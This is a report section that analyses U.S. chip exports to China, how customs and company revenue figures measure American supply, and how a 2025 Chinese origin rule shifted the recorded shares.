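Finally, the declaration separates American goods from foreign ones. A chip made in Oregon is a domestic export, while a chip made in Taiwan that enters a California warehouse and leaves unchanged for China is a foreign-origin export. Figures for "U.S. exports" normally include both. The Census Bureau leaves out goods in transit, so a Taiwanese chip that is only transferred between planes in Alaska is not counted. These distinctions affect how the Nvidia chips that now pass through the United States on their way to China are counted.

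The chip export figures omit some shipments, and exporters declare others late. The bureau estimates shipments worth $2,500 or less as a single total per country, so small parcels of chips aren't counted under the chip heading. Late declarations came to $0.3 billion in December 2025, or 0.2 percent of that month's exports. The bureau corrects its figures for individual products and countries only once a year, in June. It considers reporting mistakes negligible for the national total but warns that they can affect figures for a single product. It has also found that exporters do not file all the required documents.

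### What the public figures leave out

The monthly value of U.S. processor exports to China is public, but the names of the sellers and buyers are confidential. The public figures therefore can't show whether a shipment went to a washing-machine factory or a supercomputing centre.

U.S. export figures also don't show how powerful a chip is, because the code for processors and controllers is as broad as its Chinese counterpart. Watson (2020), in *Characteristics of the Integrated Circuit Industries in the U.S. and China*, a briefing from the U.S. International Trade Commission, explains that a controlled chip gets a separate export-control classification based on its technical specifications. The public trade figures don't include this classification. Slawson and Anderson (2025), in *US Exports to China*, a report for an association of American companies that do business there, say their data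 can't separate advanced chips from older ones.

*U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan 2020), a CSET study, reports that less than 2 percent of American exports to China in 2019 were controlled. That figure covers goods of every kind, and the controlled share of chip exports may well have been larger. Still, total U.S. chip exports to China, like China's total chip imports, can hold steady even while the U.S. government refuses every licence for advanced chips.

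An export to China is also not necessarily a sale to a Chinese company. Watson notes that foreign-owned companies in China carry out the vast majority of its chip trade, and that they trade largely with their own affiliates. U.S. statistics classify this as related-party trade when one side owns at least 6 percent of the other. Intel, for example, has a plant in Chengdu that packages and tests processors. When Intel sends unfinished processors there from Oregon, the United States records a chip export to China at the price one part of Intel charges another, even though the finished processors may end up in laptops in Germany.

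### The series since 2018

The table gives U.S. exports in billions of dollars. Slawson and Anderson's figures, in the second column, cover "semiconductors and components", a category that includes diodes and other parts as well as chips. The last two columns cover heading 8542 only. Their 2022 figures come from OEC and their 2023 figures from TrendEconomy's *Annual International Trade Statistics by Country (HS)* (2024). For 2024, the mainland figure comes from World's Top Exports and the Hong Kong figure from Trading Economics' *United States Exports of electrical, electronic equipment to Hong Kong*. All four services republish official trade data.

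| Year | Semiconductors and components, mainland | Chips (8542), mainland | Chips (8542), Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8.1 | – | – |
| 2019 | 9.7 | – | – |
| 2020 | 12.0 | – | – |
| 2021 | 14.2 | – | – |
| 2022 | 11.0 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 10.5 | 8.7 | 2.9 |

OEC puts total American chip exports in 2022 at $49.8 billion and TrendEconomy at about $51 billion, so differences of 2 or 3 percent between years mean little.

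Including Hong Kong makes a much bigger difference. It added a third to the mainland figure in 2024 and more than half in 2023. It also makes the yearly changes smaller, because exports to Hong Kong stayed nearly flat. Chip exports to the mainland fell 47 percent in 2023 and rose 70 percent in 2024. With Hong Kong included, exports fell 39 percent and then rose 47 percent.

Miller gives the often-quoted figure of "over $11 billion" for American chip exports to China, including Hong Kong. He labels it 2023, but that looks like a slip. The 2023 figures in the table add up to $7.9 billion, or about $9 billion with diodes and transistors, while the 2024 figures add up to $11.6 billion.

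The table stops at 2024, but exports in a broader category put an upper limit on chip exports for two months of 2025. Chips belong to chapter 85 of the Harmonized System, which covers electrical goods. American exports to China under the whole chapter were $1.43 billion in August 2025 and $1.23 billion in September, according to CEIC's *United States Exports*. Chips made up 57 percent of the chapter in 2024, based on figures in Trading Economics' *United States Exports of electrical, electronic equipment to China*. At the same share, chip exports would have been about $0.8 billion in August and $0.7 billion in September, close to the 2024 monthly average of $0.73 billion. American exports of all goods to China fell by about a quarter in 2025, a year of steep tariffs on both sides, so chips probably held up better than most products.

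The monthly totals for all goods are even less useful for 2026. Exports to the mainland were $9.6 billion in September and had stayed between $8.7 billion and $9.7 billion since May, according to FRED's *U.S. Exports of Goods by F.A.S. Basis to Mainland China*. Chip exports could have doubled or halved without changing that total much. In December 2020, for instance, the United States sent China $3.06 billion of soybeans and $0.98 billion of chips, so an ordinary change in the soybean trade would have hidden a large change in chips. The Hong Kong total varies more. It fell from $5.3 billion in May 2026 to $2.4 billion in August, then rose to $3.8 billion in September, according to FRED's *U.S. Exports of Goods by F.A.S. Basis to Hong Kong*. Chips made up only about a tenth of the Hong Kong total in 2024.

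### Why exports halved and then recovered

U.S. exports of semiconductors and components to mainland China rose 75 percent from 2018 to 2021, while Washington was tightening its rules, most of all against Huawei. Khan, writing in the middle of the rise, offered several possible reasons: Chinese companies may have been stockpiling in case of a ban, China's technology industry was growing fast, and the United States had loosened some of its controls in 2014 and 2016. The export figures don't show how much each factor contributed, and only the last is a change in China's access to chips.

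The fall that followed looks, at first, like the controls at work. When the US-China Business Council, which also published Slawson and Anderson's report, presented its 2023 figures, it blamed both China's weak recovery and the export controls. It added that Chinese customers were giving American products lower priority wherever they could buy elsewhere, as Export Compliance Daily's *US Chip Exports to China Plunge, Report Says* (2024) recounts. (The council then put exports at $6.8 billion; a year later its figure for 2023 was $6.5 billion.)

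U.S. chip exports to mainland China fell by almost half in 2023. That year, China's spending on chips from all countries fell about 16 percent, and U.S. chip exports to the rest of the world fell by less than a tenth. A general slump does not explain a difference that large, so something particular to U.S. chips, or to the companies that ship them, must have contributed.

As with China's total imports, controls were probably not the main cause of the decline, because exports rose by $4.0 billion in 2024, after the second round of restrictions. The quick recovery also makes it less likely that Chinese customers had turned away from American suppliers for political reasons.

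Slawson and Anderson's state figures suggest a more mundane explanation, that a good part of the exports may have been Intel's shipments to its own plant in Chengdu. Oregon's semiconductor exports to China rose by $2.2 billion in 2024, and New Mexico's rose by $1.7 billion, from less than $2 million the year before. Together the two states account for nearly the whole national increase. Intel has its largest American fabs in Oregon and opened an advanced packaging factory in New Mexico in January 2024, so both states' exports are probably mostly Intel's. The halving of exports in 2023 is consistent with this, since laptop sales were poor that year and Intel had less to package.

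None of this proves that the controls had no effect. Slawson and Anderson judge that the controls had no "macro effect" on the 2024 total but hurt the companies that design and make advanced chips. That seems right, so the total is a poor measure of how much the controls hurt those companies.

### What China records for the same trade

Chinese customs records of imports from the United States offer a check on U.S. export figures, but the two rarely match. For 2024, the United States recorded $8.72 billion of chip exports to the mainland, while GTAIC, a trade-data vendor, puts Chinese imports of processors and controllers from the United States at $5.76 billion. The difference between these figures does not measure an error, because the Chinese figure excludes memory chips, amplifiers and other circuits.

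The changes from year to year are easier to compare. China's imports of American processors fell by $4.1 billion in 2023 and rose by $3.3 billion in 2024. American exports of all chips to the mainland fell by $4.5 billion and then rose by $3.6 billion. In both years, the change in China's processor imports was about nine-tenths of the change in American chip exports. The swings were therefore real and mostly in processors, as one would expect if Intel was behind them.

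Even figures for exactly the same codes would differ, for four main reasons.

Hong Kong is likely the largest source of the difference between China's import figure and the U.S. export figure. Chinese customs records imports by where a chip was made, so a chip made in Oregon that reaches Shenzhen through a Hong Kong distributor counts as an import from the United States. If every American-made chip sent to Hong Kong in 2024 had continued to the mainland, China's figure could have been up to $2.9 billion higher than the American one, a gap of a third, even if both countries' records were accurate.

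The origin rule can also have the opposite effect. A Taiwanese chip that is imported into the United States and then re-exported to China counts as an American export, but Chinese customs attributes it to Taiwan. This gap should be modest for most chips, but it would grow quickly if large numbers of Taiwanese-made accelerators took that route.

Freight and insurance to the Chinese border probably add a percent or two at most to the Chinese value, because chips are light, expensive and travel by air. Timing matters mainly in monthly data. A shipment that leaves on 30 December and clears customs in Shanghai on 3 January falls in different years in the two records, but a similar shipment from the previous December partly offsets it.

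Trade with Canada gives a rough idea of how large these differences can be, because the United States uses Canadian import records instead of its own export declarations and publishes the adjustments. In December 2025, foreign-made goods sent on to Canada from the United States were worth $4.7 billion, by far the largest adjustment. Inland freight made up 1.5 percent of the value of U.S. exports to Canada, and American goods that reached Canada from a third country were worth $249 million. The United States has no such arrangement with China, so nobody publishes equivalent figures for the chip trade.

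According to a Bloomberg review of official data summarised by The Next Web (2026), Hong Kong sent $124 billion of chips on to mainland China between January and May 2026. That was equal to 52 percent of China's chip imports, up from about a third a decade ago. Very few of those chips can have come from the United States, because American exporters sent Hong Kong $2.9 billion of chips in all of 2024, about what the city now sends on to the mainland in four days.

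CEIC's *China-US chip trade amid Nvidia's Trump deal* reports that, in Chinese records, the average price of a chip imported from the United States rose from less than $1 in 2017 and 2018 to nearly $4 in early 2025. CEIC attributes the increase to advanced processors and AI accelerators. Advanced processors are a convincing explanation, but the role of accelerators is doubtful because Nvidia's are made in Taiwan and Chinese customs should not count them as American.

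### The Foretell forecast for 2021

CSET's method depends on people being able to forecast its metrics, and for this one there is a result. In November 2020 Foretell asked how many dollars' worth of chips the United States would export to China in the first half of 2021, using heading 8542 in UN Comtrade, the United Nations database that republishes national trade figures. Sixty-two people answered. The question survives in the archive of a successor project, as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will be the value, in dollars, of U.S. exports of semiconductor…* (2020), with the final probabilities:

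| Exports, first half of 2021 | Crowd's probability |
|---|---|
| Less than $3.9 billion | 9% |
| $3.9 to $4.5 billion | 25% |
| $4.5 to $5.1 billion | 34% |
| $5.1 to $5.7 billion | 21% |
| More than $5.7 billion | 11% |

Exports came in above $5.7 billion. The crowd had thought that less likely than anything except a collapse.

Events given an 11 percent chance should happen about one time in nine, so this outcome alone does not show that the forecast was bad. But the crowd's Brier score was 1.02, worse than the 0.80 that someone who knew nothing would have scored by giving each band 20 percent. The Brier score, a common way to grade probabilities, squares the difference between each probability and what happened (1 for the band that came true, 0 for the others) and adds up the squares, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score.

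The forecasters also had better information than they used. On 27 January 2021, more than a month before the question closed, the U.S. Census Bureau reported that chip exports to China had been $978 million in December. Six months at that rate come to $5.9 billion, which is in the top band. One month is weak evidence, and December exports might have been unusually high, but the figure should still have moved the forecast well above 11 percent. The archive contains 79 forecasts from the 62 people, so at least 45 of them never updated theirs.

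Past growth supported the same conclusion. Exports of semiconductors and components had risen about 20 percent in 2019 and 24 percent in 2020. Chips made up roughly 80 to 87 percent of that category in the years with figures for both, so chip exports would have been about $5 billion per half-year in 2020. The range the crowd considered most likely therefore implied no growth, whereas another 20 percent increase would have brought chip exports to about $6 billion per half-year.

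Perhaps the forecasters expected the new restrictions on Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to reduce exports. The question's background text mentioned that export controls could reduce China's access. If so, they assumed that tighter rules would soon lower exports, which is an easy mistake to make with this metric. CSET's scheme would have counted their forecast as a departure below the trend, a sign of shrinking access, in a year when U.S. chip exports to China reached a record.

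One result is weak evidence of how well people can forecast the series in general. The question was one of four. The others covered U.S. exports of chipmaking equipment, China's chip imports and China's equipment imports. The equipment export question used five product codes instead of one. It was never scored for 2021 because an administrator cancelled it over a data error and issued a new one for 2022, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive.

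### Chips that never touch the United States

Most of what American chip companies sell to China is missing from American export figures. Suppose a company in California designs a phone chip, pays factories in Taiwan $12 to make and package it, and sells it to a phone maker in Shenzhen for $30. The chip flies from Taipei to Shenzhen, so the United States records no chip export, even though China records a $30 import from Taiwan and the company books $30 of revenue.

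Fabless companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm normally design chips in the United States and send the designs to Taiwan as files. Khan notes that U.S. trade statistics do not count chip designs sent to foreign fabs, and that design software is also hard to capture, especially when customers use it over the internet. Watson concludes that broad trade figures give a conservative picture of the American industry's strength. "Conservative" is too mild a description for fabless companies, whose reported revenue by country is a better guide.

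Chip export figures exclude fees for licensing designs to Chinese companies, which count as trade in services. In 2016 AMD licensed processor designs to a joint venture with Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker. In 2019 the United States put Sugon on the Entity List, and AMD had to withdraw. Sugon lost AMD's technical help, but chip export figures could not reflect this loss of access to American technology.

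U.S. chip exports to China can also fall without any drop in China's access to chips. After the U.S. government put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, some American chip companies stopped supplying it, but others got around the ban by making the chips abroad, Khan reports. Moving those orders abroad would have lowered U.S. exports to China even though Huawei kept receiving chips. The U.S. government closed most of this loophole in 2020 by extending its rules to chips made abroad with American tools.

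U.S. export data can also miss American-made chips that reach China through other countries. In 2023 the United States exported $11.9 billion of chips to Mexico, more than twice as much as to mainland China, and another $4.0 billion to Malaysia. Many were bare chips sent to packaging plants. Some of those must have gone on to Chinese factories, but U.S. data list them as exports to Mexico or Malaysia. The export total also includes chips that belong to foreign companies with fabs in the United States, such as Samsung's in Texas. The series therefore measures where chips are made, and only very loosely the nationality of the companies that sell them.

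### Where a sudden change would stand out

The series is better at detecting abrupt changes in particular goods. The Census Bureau usually publishes each month's trade data about five weeks after the month ends. It breaks the data down by product code and country and lists foreign-origin goods separately from domestic ones. If the United States rarely exports a product to China, even a moderate number of shipments is easy to see.

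AI accelerators usually travel on circuit boards or inside servers, which customs officials count as computer parts or computers rather than chips. In 2024, the United States exported $934 million of computers and $631 million of computer parts to mainland China, according to World's Top Exports. If 50,000 accelerators at $25,000 each entered the United States from Taiwan and were then exported to China, they would add $1.25 billion to these two categories, increasing their combined total by 80 percent. Nearly all of the increase would be recorded as exports of foreign-origin goods. The same shipment would equal about 0.3 percent of China's chip imports for 2025.

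## How much of China's chip supply comes from the United States

In 2024 the United States supplied either about 2 percent or at least a quarter of China's chips, depending on which chips count as American. CSET's first two metrics produce the lower figure because U.S. export records include only chips that leave the United States for China. Counting chips by where they were fabricated, which company sold them or which country's law covers the sale gives other figures. These figures differ by more than most of the year-to-year changes that people use them to detect.

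### Four ways to define the share

The export share combines the customs totals of the two countries:

export share = U.S. recorded chip exports to China ÷ China's chip imports

The origin share uses Chinese records alone, because importers declare a country of origin for each shipment:

origin share = chip imports declared as U.S.-made ÷ China's chip imports

The company share ignores borders and looks at who gets paid:

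company share = China sales of U.S.-headquartered chip firms ÷ Chinese chip purchases

The reach share is about leverage. U.S. export rules cover American-made chips and some foreign ones made with American technology or tools:

reach share = chip imports that U.S. export rules can cover ÷ China's chip imports

These measures can differ widely. Suppose two chips each sell for $10 in Shenzhen. One is a phone processor that a California company designs, a Taiwanese fab makes and a Malaysian plant packages. The other is a power-management chip that a Texas company designs and makes in the United States, then packages in Malaysia.

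VerWey (2018), in *Global Value Chains*, a U.S. International Trade Commission briefing, cites a Semiconductor Industry Association estimate that design and fabrication each account for 45 percent of a chip's value and packaging for the other 10 percent. By that estimate, American work accounts for $4.50 of the $10 phone chip and $9.00 of the $10 Texas chip.

| Measure | Phone chip | Texas chip | U.S. share of the pair |
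|---|---|---|---|
| Export share | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| Origin share, if origin means the fab | $0 (Taiwan) | $10 | 50% |
| Origin share, if origin means the packaging plant | $0 (Malaysia) | $0 (Malaysia) | 0% |
| Company share | $10 | $10 | 100% |
| Reach share | $0 or $10 | $10 | 50% or 100% |
| Value added in the United States | $4.50 | $9.00 | 68% |

Neither chip appears in U.S. exports to China. The California company sends Taiwan a design file, which doesn't count as a good, and the Texas company sends unpackaged chips to Malaysia, so U.S. customs records an export to Malaysia. The origin share depends entirely on which stage of production determines a chip's origin. The company share counts both chips in full, including the $5.50 of the phone chip that pays for work in Taiwan and Malaysia. U.S. export rules generally still apply to American-made goods after they leave the country, so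 they can cover the Texas chip. Whether they cover the phone chip depends on its specifications and buyer.

Value added is arguably what people mean when they ask how much of a chip is American, but no official statistic measures it chip by chip. VerWey used the 45-45-10 split to explain why the United States was running growing chip deficits with Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand and Indonesia, none of which had a chip industry of its own. The United States credited these countries in its trade data with the full value of chips they had only packaged. The split is an average from before the AI boom. An accelerator sells for many times what it costs to make, so design must account for much more than 45 percent of its price.

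### The shares for 2024

For three of the shares, 2024 is the most recent year with usable figures. It is also the last full year before a tariff dispute changed how importers declare the origin of chips.

| Share | U.S. part | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export share | $8.7 billion | $386 billion | 2.3% |
| Export share, with Hong Kong | $11.6 billion | $386 billion | 3.0% |
| Origin share (January–August) | $7.5 billion | $245.8 billion | 3.0% |
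| Company share (four firms) | $57 billion | $226 billion | 25% |
| Reach share | unknown | $386 billion | about 3% to nearly 100% |

The export share was also 2.3 percent in 2022, and it was 1.5 percent in 2023. The United States exported $50.6 billion of chips to all countries in 2024, according to World's Top Exports' *Electronic Circuit Component Exports by Country*, so the share would have been only 13 percent that year even if all of them had gone to China.

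The export share including Hong Kong matches the origin share to the decimal, partly by coincidence. It includes chips that stayed in Hong Kong or went on to countries other than China. The origin share counts American-made chips that reached China by any route, but only if the importer declared them as American, and many importers of such chips apparently did not in 2024.

The company share in the table is the China revenue of Qualcomm, Nvidia, Intel and AMD divided by China's net chip imports, which are its chip imports minus the $160 billion of chips it exported that year. The table uses net imports because gross imports count some chips twice, whereas a company normally records each sale once.

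### Where fabs make China's chips

The Digital Economy Laboratory at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing (对外经济贸易大学数字经济实验室) publishes monthly reports of Chinese customs data by country of origin for heading 8542. The table shows each origin's share of the value of China's chip imports. The figures for early 2025 can be calculated from the laboratory's growth rates for early 2026.

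| Origin | Jan–Aug 2024 | Jan–Mar 2025 | July 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Jan–Mar 2026, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 36.0% | 35.0% | 36.3% | 33.2% | 42.5 |
| South Korea | 22.1% | 21.5% | 21.2% | 26.6% | 34.1 |
| Japan | 4.8% | 4.8% | 7.4% | 8.6% | 11.1 |
| United States | 3.0% | 4.2% | 8.1% | 7.8% | 10.0 |
| Malaysia | 5.5% | 6.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.8 |

Taiwan and South Korea together supply well over half of China's chip imports. Taiwan's fabs make most of the processors designed by fabless companies, including American ones, so a good part of the Taiwanese total counts as American when shares are measured by company. South Korea mainly sells memory. Its share jumped in early 2026 because memory prices rose sharply, which pushed down the shares of countries that sell China other chips.

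The laboratory's list probably omits Chinese chips that return from abroad, which should not count as foreign supply. OEC puts these imports at $51 billion in 2022, second only to imports from Taiwan. If they make up most of the unlisted remainder for 2024, excluding them from the total would raise the U.S. origin share from 3.0 to about 3.7 percent.

The U.S. and Malaysian shares of China's chip imports changed between the first quarter of 2025 and July, too quickly for factory moves to explain. In July, imports of American chips were 194 percent higher than a year earlier, and imports of Malaysian chips were 71 percent lower, according to 对外经济贸易大学数字经济实验室.

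### The notice of April 2025

On 11 April 2025 Beijing announced that it would raise its retaliatory tariff on American goods from 84 to 125 percent, so chip importers had to know which chips were American. The same day, the China Semiconductor Industry Association (CSIA), a state-backed body that represents the country's largest chip companies, sent its members an "urgent notice" on WeChat. The notice told them to declare the location of the wafer fab as a chip's country of origin, whether or not the chip had been packaged.

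Geopolitechs' *The Impact of the Tariff War on China's Semiconductor Market* explains the legal reasoning. When several countries take part in making a good, Chinese regulations assign it to the country of the last "substantial transformation", which is mainly judged by whether the work changed the good's tariff classification. For chips, the notice specifies a change in the first four digits. Fabrication meets this test because it turns blank silicon wafers, which have their own heading, into integrated circuits under heading 8542. Packaging does not confer origin because the circuits fall under 8542 both before and after it.

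A Shenzhen factory would still pay $10 for the California company's phone chip, which counts as Taiwanese. The Texas chip would cost $22.50 with the tariff, even though both chips arrived from Malaysia and both sellers were American.

InnovationAus' *US outsourced chipmakers will escape China’s tariffs* lists which U.S. companies the tariffs would affect, citing EETop, an online forum for Chinese chipmakers. Qualcomm and AMD were safe because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes their chips. Intel, Texas Instruments, Analog Devices and onsemi were exposed because they run fabs in the United States. Share prices split the same way within hours, with AMD up 6 percent and Nvidia up 2.6 percent, while Intel fell more than 6 percent and Texas Instruments more than 8 percent.

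The exposed companies faced the tax on only part of their output. Geopolitechs notes that most American companies that own fabs have some of them abroad, and that chips from those fabs do not count as American under the rule. Intel, for example, makes processors in Ireland and Israel as well as in Oregon and Arizona. But He Hui, a research director at the technology consultancy Omdia, said it was clear that China would still tax some American-made chips even if they had been packaged in China.

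China's imports of chips declared as American came to $12.9 billion in the first seven months of 2025, about twice as much as a year earlier. Trivium China's *China says 125% tariff will hit US-origin chips* had predicted that imports of US-origin chips would "stop almost overnight", but Beijing soon exempted some chips, and in May the two governments suspended most of the new tariffs.

### Whether the rule was new

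Sources disagree about whether the notice changed the rule or only explained it. According to Geopolitechs, China was keeping the standard it used before the trade war. *Chip war* (South China Morning Post, 2025) carried both views. Its headline said that China "amends" the place of origin, while its text said that the association "clarified" it. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein called the notice a big surprise because investors had generally assumed that a chip's origin was where it was packaged.

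Geopolitechs seems right about the law. The regulations it quotes already contained the tariff-classification test, and a trade association cannot change them.

But the customs data support Bernstein's account of what importers were doing. Malaysia packages many chips but fabricates few. If importers had always declared the country of fabrication as the origin, Malaysia could hardly have accounted for 6.4 percent of China's chip imports in early 2025, more than Japan or the United States. A year later its share was 0.6 percent. Imports from the rest of Southeast Asia fell similarly, except those from Singapore, which has large fabs. Excluding Singapore, China's chip imports from the region fell from about $10.9 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while its total chip imports grew 45 percent.

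China imported more from the countries with fabs. Over the same year, imports rose 169 percent from the United States, 162 percent from Israel, 159 percent from Ireland and 265 percent from Germany, according to 对外经济贸易大学数字经济实验室. Intel's fabs probably explain much of the increase for Israel and Ireland. So the notice restated an existing rule that many importers had not been following, and most of them then began to follow it.

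### A larger share of the same supply

Suppose China imports $100 billion of chips in a year. Importers declare $4 billion as American and $6 billion as Malaysian, but American fabs made half of the Malaysian ones. The next year, the same factories ship the same chips to the same buyers at the same prices, but importers now declare the country where each chip was fabricated. The U.S. share rises from 4 to 7 percent, and Malaysia's falls from 6 to 3 percent. An analyst who treated the origin share as a measure of supply would report that American supply had grown by three-quarters, and might attribute the growth to better relations between the two countries.

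Something close to this happened in 2025, and U.S. records help show how much of the change was relabelling. In 2024 China recorded about $0.94 billion a month in imports of American chips, and the United States recorded $0.73 billion a month in chip exports to the mainland, a ratio of 1.3. In July 2025 the Chinese figure was $3.04 billion. U.S. chip exports, estimated from exports of electrical goods in general, were still only about $0.8 billion in August and $0.7 billion in September, so the ratio had risen to around four. American factories were not shipping many more chips directly to China, but Chinese customs had begun to identify American chips that arrived from other countries.

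Some of the earlier growth was real. The origin share was already rising before the notice, from about 2.4 percent in the first eight months of 2023 to 3.0 percent in the same months of 2024 and 4.2 percent in early 2025. That fits the recovery in U.S. exports in 2024. Between early 2025 and July, the monthly value of American chips rose by another $1.8 billion, probably mostly because of relabelling.

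The newer figures are better for learning where fabs make China's chips. American fabs probably supplied about 6 to 8 percent of China's chip imports in 2024 too, and the recorded 3.0 percent was too low. The increase from 3.0 to 7.8 percent is therefore not evidence of a trend.

Chips from other countries have the same problem. Japan's chip exports to China rose 47.9 percent to $28.7 billion in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Japan's Chip Exports to China Surge as Bilateral Trade Rebounds* (2026), which quotes an analyst attributing the increase to AI demand. China Economic Review's *Japan’s chip exports to China rise in 2025 despite geopolitics* traces the figure to a white paper from the Japanese Chamber of Commerce and Industry in China. The numbers appear to be Chinese import records, although the white paper calls them Japanese exports. It reports that exports of chipmaking equipment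 fell 2.3 percent to $14 billion, which implies $14.3 billion for 2024. Chinese customs recorded the same amount of equipment imports from Japan that year, according to TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025).

If so, the notice also affects the figure for Japanese chips, because a chip made in a Japanese fab and packaged in the Philippines would have counted as Japanese from April. China's imports of Japanese chips rose from an average of $1.4 billion a month in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.75 billion in July, months before memory prices rose sharply. AI demand may well explain much of what happened later in the year.

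Tariffs give companies a reason to move production, which would change these figures. The consultancy ICwise argued that the rule could persuade chipmakers to put fabs outside the United States, the South China Morning Post reports. If a Texas company moved production of a chip to Japan, the share of chips with U.S. origin would fall, but the share from U.S. companies would stay the same. Bernstein's analysts pointed out that a fab is far harder to move than a packaging plant, so such a move would take years.

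### CEIC's higher figures

A widely available estimate puts the U.S. share much higher. CEIC reports that the United States supplied 10 to 12 percent of China's chip imports around 2017, about 4 percent in 2023 and about 10 percent in early 2025. It does not specify which product codes this series covers.

UN Comtrade is the usual place to check such a claim. Its figures for China come from Chinese customs, so under heading 8542 they should agree with the ones the university laboratory uses. Those figures are well below CEIC's:

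| Period | CEIC | Heading 8542 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 4% | about 2.4% (January–August) |
| Early 2025 | about 10% | 4.2% (January–March) |
| July 2025 | – | 8.1% |

In a report on China's chip trade, SemiMedia (2024), a trade-press site, also puts the U.S. share below 3 percent by 2023.

A narrower set of codes does not explain the difference. If CEIC had counted only processors and controllers, its figure for 2023 should have been lower still. China imported roughly $170 billion of these chips that year, of which about $2.5 billion, or 1.5 percent, came from the United States. Leaving out the chips that China imports from itself would raise the 2023 share to about 3 percent, which is closer to CEIC's figure but still below it.

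Estimates of the U.S. share could differ because they use different totals for China's chip imports. OEC puts those imports at $232 billion in 2022, while Chinese customs reported $416 billion. Dividing U.S. exports of $9.6 billion by OEC's total gives a share of 4.1 percent, nearly twice the 2.3 percent obtained with the customs total.

The figure for 2017 is also hard to reconcile with U.S. records. China imported $312 billion of chips in 2018, and 10 percent of that would be $31 billion, but U.S. exports of all semiconductors and components to the mainland were $8.1 billion that year. Chips that reached China through Hong Kong and Southeast Asia would account for some of the gap. To account for all of it, they would have to be worth nearly three times as much as the direct exports, and importers seem to have declared many of them as Malaysian at the time.

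CEIC's series and the customs data both show a long decline to 2023 and a recovery afterwards. However, CEIC's levels are not comparable with shares based on heading 8542, and "about 10 percent" is not a reliable figure for early 2025.

### What company revenue adds

Chip companies' annual reports include sales of chips that customs records assign to Taiwan. Companies listed in the United States must disclose their revenue from their main markets, and four of the largest reported these amounts from China, including Hong Kong, for their 2024 financial years: $17.8 billion for Qualcomm, $17.1 billion for Nvidia, $15.5 billion for Intel and $6.2 billion for AMD. (Nvidia's year ended in January 2025 and Qualcomm's in September 2024.) The total, about $57 billion, was more than six times the value of all chips that U.S. customs recorded as shipped to mainland China in 2024.

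China's net chip imports that year were about $226 billion, so the four companies' sales equalled 25 percent of net imports. Net imports only approximate Chinese purchases, since they leave out chips that Chinese buyers get from domestic fabs. The *McClean Report November 2025* (2025), by the chip market analysis firm TechInsights, estimates China's chip market more directly, forecasting $183.0 billion for 2025. The four companies' 2024 sales equal 31 percent of that forecast, though the two figures cover different years.

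The full company share must be higher, because Micron, Broadcom, Texas Instruments, Analog Devices and others also sell billions of dollars of chips in China. American firms had nearly half of the world market when VerWey wrote in 2018, so a company share of a third or more in China would not be surprising, even after several years of export controls.

These revenue figures also have a weakness, because "China" can mean different things in an annual report. A company may sort its sales by billing address, place of delivery or the customer's headquarters. Suppose an American chip company sells a modem to a contract manufacturer in Zhengzhou, which puts it into an iPhone. The sale counts as Chinese by place of delivery but as American by the headquarters of the company whose product contains the modem, and neither method shows where the phone ends up, which may be France.

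The place where a customer is billed can differ from the place where its chips are shipped. In Nvidia's report for the year that ended in January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18 percent of revenue, but less than 2 percent of shipments went there. Nvidia explained that customers centralise their invoices in Singapore, while the goods nearly always go elsewhere. Some of those customers could have been Chinese companies buying for data centres abroad, and many were surely American, but the public figures do not separate them.

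The 25 percent figure could therefore be too high or too low. Billing records miss purchases that a Chinese company makes through a Singapore subsidiary, but they include chips that a Shenzhen plant puts in servers for an American customer. Some of the revenue is not for chips. Qualcomm's includes patent fees from Chinese phone makers, and Nvidia's includes boards and complete systems, which customs would not record under heading 8542. A margin of error of several percentage points either way seems reasonable. That is large, but still far too small to explain the difference from the 2 or 3 percent in customs records.

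Company revenue data is also less timely than Chinese customs data, which is published monthly. Most companies give a detailed breakdown by country once a year, weeks or months after the year ends. When revenue falls, the breakdown doesn't show whether the company lost a licence, a customer or a price war.

### Why the reach of U.S. rules can only be bounded

The reach share can't be much lower than the origin share, because U.S. rules cover American-made goods wherever they are. The origin share was 3.0 percent in 2024 as importers declared it, and perhaps 6 to 8 percent by place of fabrication.

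In principle, Washington could write a rule that applied U.S. export controls to close to 100 percent of the chips China imports. The foreign direct product rule already covers some chips made abroad with American technology or tools, and nearly every modern fab in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan has machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA.

The real figure is somewhere in between. Public customs data can't show where, because they don't record a chip's performance, its buyer or the machines used to make it, any of which can determine whether a U.S. rule applies. For example, the rules might cover a Taiwanese processor sold to Huawei but not the same processor sold to a washing-machine maker.

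The share can also change without any change in trade. Suppose China imports $100 billion of chips, of which American fabs made $8 billion. Foreign fabs using American tools made another $87 billion, but U.S. rules cover those chips only when the buyer is one of a few listed companies, which together buy $10 billion of them. The reach share is 18 percent. If Washington then lists another company that buys $7 billion of these chips, the share rises to 25 percent before any shipment changes.

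The reach share sets an upper limit on the chips Washington could restrict if it chose to. A chip within reach is not necessarily one that China could lose, and most American-made chips need no licence for ordinary Chinese buyers. Of the four shares, only the reach share can count a chip that a foreign company makes abroad and ships straight to China, so the other three would understate American leverage even with perfect records.

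### The same gap in chipmaking equipment

Chipmaking tools show a similar gap between customs records and company sales, and the evidence is easier to interpret because three American companies dominate the trade. *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain shift*, a Nikkei Asia analysis of Chinese customs data republished by KrASIA, found that direct imports of tools from the United States fell more than 34 percent in 2025, to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. In fiscal 2025, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had combined sales of nearly $19 billion in China, which accounted for more than 30 percent of each company's sales.

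China imported $47.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to TrendForce. About $3 billion of that, or 6 percent, came directly from the United States. Fiscal 2025 sales by the three companies equal about 40 percent of China's 2024 import total. This is a rough figure because it compares different years and the sales include some services.

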